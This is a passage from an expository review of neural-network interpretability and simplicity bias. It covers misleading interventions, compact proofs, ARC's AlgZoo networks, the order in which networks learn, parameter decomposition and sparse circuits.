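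The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network received four items and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With rotations, the match to the most natural algorithms was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with a flexible map it was nearly perfect in every layer. A flexible map still scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

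The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one variable, recording the order of the names. With a flexible map, it matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage of training.

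These scores came from sentences that had not been used to train the map, so ordinary test data did not expose the problem. But the map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore argue that such tests should check whether a map works on new kinds of input. Running the same test on an untrained network is another useful control, because a high score there cannot come from anything the network has learned.

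The proof also no longer applies if $\varphi$ is restricted to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the score with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which suggests that this score depends more on what the network has learned. But some concepts may not lie along straight directions, and the researchers found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that even simple maps can mislead. In it, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular. An added neuron records the subject's gender but affects nothing. This neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another number inside the model is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The state is then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman".

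If the map instead uses the diagonal direction, (1, 1), as its coordinate, copying that coordinate from the woman's run into the man's run adds 2 to both numbers. The state becomes (0, 1), and the model outputs "are". The swap makes it look as if gender determines the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect in normal use. The researchers report such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

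In an earlier dispute about misleading interventions, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way can still be useful for predicting and manipulating a model, according to a summary by Méloux and colleagues. This is a good defence of the method as a tool for control, but it does not show that the model normally uses the algorithm.

The criticism applies less to several interventions described earlier. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies that they had identified from the weights of the addition network, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn switched off groups of neurons in the image classifier. Neither team trained a map to produce the result their explanation predicted.

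### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A stricter approach is to use an explanation of a network to prove something about it. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that output the largest of several numbers, aiming to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value.

One can always prove that a network computes a given function by running it on every input. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers from 1 to 64, this takes about 16.8 million runs. An explanation of how the network works may allow a shorter proof. If the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, one can check how strongly each number attracts attention instead of checking every combination of four.

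*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high minimum after a short calculation. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks everything against the actual weights, but the minimum will then be uselessly low or the calculation long.

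Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the strength of a proof's guarantee can serve as a measure of how faithful an explanation is. Their main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small terms, each at most 0.01 in size. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1 or less. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. In a deeper network, these allowances accumulate from layer to layer.

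In this study, Gross and colleagues tested the method only on a toy task, with one-layer, attention-only transformers. A good proof also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one, since two different explanations could lead to equally good proofs.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants researchers to estimate a network's accuracy by deducing it from the weights instead of measuring it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate and does not require it to come with a guarantee. To test this idea, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task.

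ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has two neurons and ten parameters, and handles lists of two numbers, where the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand. After the first number, $x_0$, its neurons hold $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After the second, $x_1$, they hold

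$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

The score for the first position is the first neuron's final value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the list 3, 5, the final values are 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but its weights are not exact. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and constant within each of six regions bounded by lines from the origin. In four of the regions, comparing the two coefficients is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes. For the answer to be right throughout those two regions, the coefficients would have to be equal,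 but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

This small difference tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The test inputs come from a bell curve and point in every direction equally often. The error rate is therefore the total tilt divided by a full circle:

$$\frac{1}{2{,}048 \times 2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. Measuring the rate by trial would take tens of thousands of examples, while the deduction takes only a few operations.

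ARC also has a test for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. The test assigns a number of bits to each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, where one bit is as surprising as correctly guessing one coin toss. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four easy regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each, making 40 bits in total. An explanation is complete if its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to find the network. ARC considers it plausible that this explanation meets this standard, though it has no exact figure for the training.

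Checking every region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 parameters, which handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as testing on random examples. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network.

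The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what some of the neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4, for instance, approximately follow the rules

$$n_2 \leftarrow n_2 + n_4, \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

where the right-hand sides use the old values and $x$ is the new number. On the numbers 4, 9 and 7, they behave like this:

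| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The total is the largest number so far, and neuron 4 shows how much the latest number raised it. Three other neurons use these two values to find the largest number when one recent entry is left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum is the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons instead of 16.

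Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to its handmade version. It also has no account of how the errors in its approximations combine. ARC therefore cannot yet deduce the 95.3 per cent from the weights as efficiently as it can estimate it by testing examples, and has made doing so a public challenge.

ARC's standard is demanding, but an estimate can be accurate without a person being able to understand it, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. The standard also concerns accuracy on one distribution of inputs, so it would not by itself reveal the failures on unfamiliar data that Friedman and colleagues found. But it shows how much an explanation can leave out. The template rule for Casper's image classifier reproduces nearly all of the network's labels, yet nobody has deduced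 that network's accuracy from its weights.

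## Why training finds simple rules, and where the remaining complexity lies

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how complicated its rule is. ARC cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, yet one template and a band test reproduce nearly all the labels of Casper's image classifier, which has more than 80,000. A large network can represent simple rules as well as complicated ones. It is more likely to end with a simple one because of the order in which networks learn and the kinds of function they tend to compute even before training.

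### Linear rules come first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on four yes-or-no tasks, such as telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Throughout training, they used a measure from information theory to check whether each network got the same cases right as a linear classifier, which applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of the inputs.

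Let $Y$ be the right label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the linear classifier's. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that the network's prediction reveals about the label. $I(F;Y|L)$ is the number of bits it still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction. The difference,

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

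Suppose that the network and the linear classifier are each right 80 per cent of the time and the two labels are equally common. Each prediction then gives 0.28 bits of information about the label. If the two always agree, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success. If they make their mistakes independently, the two predictions together give 0.46 bits, so the network adds 0.18 bits to what the linear classifier gives. The linear classifier then accounts for only the remaining 0.10 of the network's 0.28 bits, or 34 per cent.

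One task was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's success. An equally good classifier with random mistakes would have accounted for 31 per cent. The researchers chose the linear classifier that best fitted the network for this task, which probably raised the figure, but they found the same pattern on the other tasks, where they used the best linear classifier for the labels.

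They then trained an 18-layer network on the same CIFAR-10 task and compared it with convolutional networks with two, four and six layers. Each small network accounted for most of the large one's success up to a certain point in training and then levelled off. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

This is evidence that the network behaves like a linear classifier on ordinary images. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the network's boundary between the classes may be very complicated even when a linear classifier matches most of its predictions.

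### Simple statistics of the data

A least-squares fit depends only on averages and on how pairs of quantities vary together. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers rely on such statistics early in training and use more complicated patterns only later.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing images. They altered pictures from one class, such as aeroplanes, just enough for the averages and covariances of the pixels to match those of another class, such as trucks. A network that relies on these statistics should classify the edited aeroplanes as trucks.

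After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of convolutional network gave the new label to more than 40 per cent of the edited CIFAR-10 images. Random guessing would give it to 10 per cent, and a network unaffected by the edits would give it to far fewer. As training continued, the networks became much less sensitive to averages and covariances. Sensitivity fell little on MNIST, probably because these statistics are enough to produce recognisable digits.

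Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, report that networks continue to label correctly the images that a linear classifier gets right. The two results are compatible because this one concerns ordinary images and the other concerns edited ones. A network can keep labelling those images correctly while coming to rely on different features of them.

Language models go through a similar sequence. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on random text that matched the training data only in how often single tokens, or pairs of tokens, occur. The models' error on this text fell for the first 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models it later fell again, apparently because they had learned to infer the pattern from the earlier part of the text.

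*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order of learning in networks that remove noise from images. This fits the success of the linear filter, which uses only the average image and the covariances.

However, training does not always find the simplest rule first. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, and it memorised its training pairs long before it could add new ones.

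### A preference that exists before training

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues asked which functions a network computes when its weights are random. Their network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network could represent all of them.

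The researchers drew 100 million random sets of weights and measured the complexity $K$ of each resulting function by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 has a short description, while a random list has none much shorter than itself. The probability of a particular function fell roughly as

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

The probability that random weights produce a given function of complexity $K$ falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, while the number of such functions grows as $2^K$. These effects cancel, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be $2^{45}$ times as likely as those with a complexity of 10 bits.

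To test whether this preference helps a network generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting from larger random weights. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About $2^{64}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than guessing. The network with the stronger preference did much better on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Larger starting weights also reduced accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

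*Neural Redshift* (2024) also finds this kind of bias without gradient descent, and notes that it depends on the activation function, the fixed function each neuron applies to its combined input. Nakkiran and colleagues instead emphasise the training process. Both probably contribute, and Mingard and colleagues accept that training can add further biases.

### When the preference is a handicap

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with curves optimised separately for each dataset. It measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

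In image classification, the best curves resembled smooth versions of ReLU and improved accuracy only slightly. When the networks had to predict a digit as a number instead of a category, the optimised curves clearly helped, and the resulting functions were more complex. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, but the optimised curves closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. A preference for smooth functions makes such jumps hard to learn, although simple functions suited some of the tables well.

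Another possibility, raised by *Position* (2026), is that networks favour the most frequent patterns in their training data, and natural data happens to contain many simple ones. The experiment with random weights is evidence against this as a full explanation, because it used no data, but it covered only small yes-or-no functions.

### What "simple" counts

A nearest-neighbour rule fits on one line, but the measure of similarity that it uses may take millions of parameters to write down. Description length includes both. It is the number of bits needed to communicate a set of answers:

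$$\text{total} = \text{rule} + \text{features} + \text{mistakes}$$

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same images and the same labelled examples, and the receiver needs yes-or-no labels for 1,000 new images. Sending the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. The sender could instead send the rule "copy the label of the nearest example", which takes perhaps 50 bits, and then identify the images it gets wrong. If the rule compares raw pixels and gets 20 per cent of the images wrong, identifying them takes about 720 bits. A learned measure of similarity might get only 2 per cent wrong, but the sender would also have to send 100 numbers of 8 bits each.

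| New images | Similarity | Rule | Features | Mistakes | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Raw pixels | 50 | 0 | 720 | 770 |
| 1,000 | Learned | 50 | 800 | 140 | 990 |
| 10,000 | Raw pixels | 50 | 0 | 7,210 | 7,260 |
| 10,000 | Learned | 50 | 800 | 1,410 | 2,260 |

The rule takes 50 bits in every row. On 1,000 images, the learned features add more bits than they save, but on 10,000 they cut the total by more than two thirds. Calling both methods "nearest neighbours" obscures this difference.

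A parameter count can greatly overstate the complexity of the features, since many parameters may do little, as in the table model TabICLv2. No general method can find the shortest description of the features, so researchers have to rely on estimates such as compressed length.

A function can also have a much shorter description than the mechanism that computes it. For the network that adds modulo 113, listing the answers to its training pairs would take about 26,000 bits, while "add and take the remainder" takes very few. But a description of how the network adds must also include the waves it uses and the weights that produce them.

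### Splitting a network into simpler parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for short descriptions of mechanisms. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but needlessly long, and a single neuron may take part in several unrelated calculations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's full list of parameters as a sum of components:

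$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Each component can extend over many neurons and layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then keeps the few most important ones and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. A penalty also favours components with low-rank matrices. The simplest of these, a matrix of rank one, responds to activity along one direction and produces output along another.

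The researchers tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One had 50 neurons and computed $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ separately for 100 inputs, so the calculations had to share neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 calculations. Disabling half the components usually did little harm if the component for the active input remained. But some components also carried part of a second calculation, and the method was sensitive to its settings and required too much computation for large networks.

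*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a later version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 main weight matrices into rank-one pieces, and the model used about 10,000 of them. Processing each token took 205 of these on average, or about 2 per cent. Making more pieces available did not increase the number in use, which suggests that this number depends on the model and not just on the method's settings.

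This shortens the description of a single prediction, but not necessarily of the whole model. Writing down one piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 pieces take between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. Even specifying which 205 pieces a token needs can take about 1,400 bits.

The short descriptions also lose accuracy. The original model's prediction error (loss) was 2.71. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for "important". The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

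The other pieces are only approximately unimportant. In principle, no combination of them should matter, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging combination, the gap between the outputs and the original model's grew from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160, where 0 means identical predictions. The researchers doubt that complete resistance to such searches is desirable.

### Training networks to be sparse

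Another approach is to make a network simpler during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. The researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its ability to do a chosen task.

One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit used two neurons to detect the opening mark and determine its type, and an attention step to copy the type to the end of the text. It could still do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed without it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only on a task with a very short rule.

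At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Using larger models improved this trade-off. Sparse models are inefficient to train and run, and OpenAI says large parts of their computation remain unexplained. The results do not show that ordinary language models contain equally small circuits.

A simple mechanism can also be dense. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 on-or-off inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were on. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in a seemingly random pattern.

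For any pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, C has the negative weight for both, and B1 and B2 have one of each. If one ignores the other inputs and adds a constant of 0.05 before ReLU, the groups respond as follows:

| Group | Both off | Only second on | Only first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
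| B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. Every neuron contributes to every answer, so counting connections would make the network look complicated, even though a few lines of code could generate one like it. Training produced this design even when the network had enough neurons to use a separate one for each pair.

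### What a simple last step shows

If a network turns out to be equivalent to a simple method, some researchers would conclude that its sophistication was an illusion or that its benchmark was too easy. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. An apparent one probably relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in one dataset but not elsewhere.

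The best evidence that a benchmark is easy is a simple rule that does equally well on the *raw* inputs, as with the aftershock network, because it shows that learned features aren't needed to reach that score. But a rule that does well on an easy benchmark isn't necessarily a shortcut. Aftershocks really are related to distance, so the simple formula was a good answer to an easy version of the problem. To show that a rule is a shortcut, researchers need data on which it fails.

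The opposite view is that the learned features account for the network's success, and that the last step reveals little about them. Many classifiers end with a weighted sum by design, so finding a logistic regression there is expected. In the CIFAR-10 task that Nakkiran and colleagues used, no linear classifier on the pixels was very accurate, but the 18-layer network was more than 90 per cent accurate. Its last step is also a linear classifier, so the improvement must come from the earlier layers.

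Mingard and colleagues think learned features probably help explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also note that kernel methods derived from infinitely wide networks reach low error on CIFAR-10. Those methods use a fixed measure of similarity, so learned features are not necessary for generalising well, though they may explain much of deep networks' remaining advantage.

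Applying the same last step to raw inputs and to learned features directly measures what the features add. One such test compared the table model KernelICL with nearest neighbours on the raw diabetes measurements. The result modestly supports the second view, but the test covered few patients.

A feature that predicts the label can still be a shortcut. Teney and colleagues found that when more than one feature of an image predicted the label, changing the activation function could change which features networks tended to learn. Accuracy on such images is not enough to tell which feature a network has learned, even if its last step is simple. Testing this requires images on which the features predict different labels.
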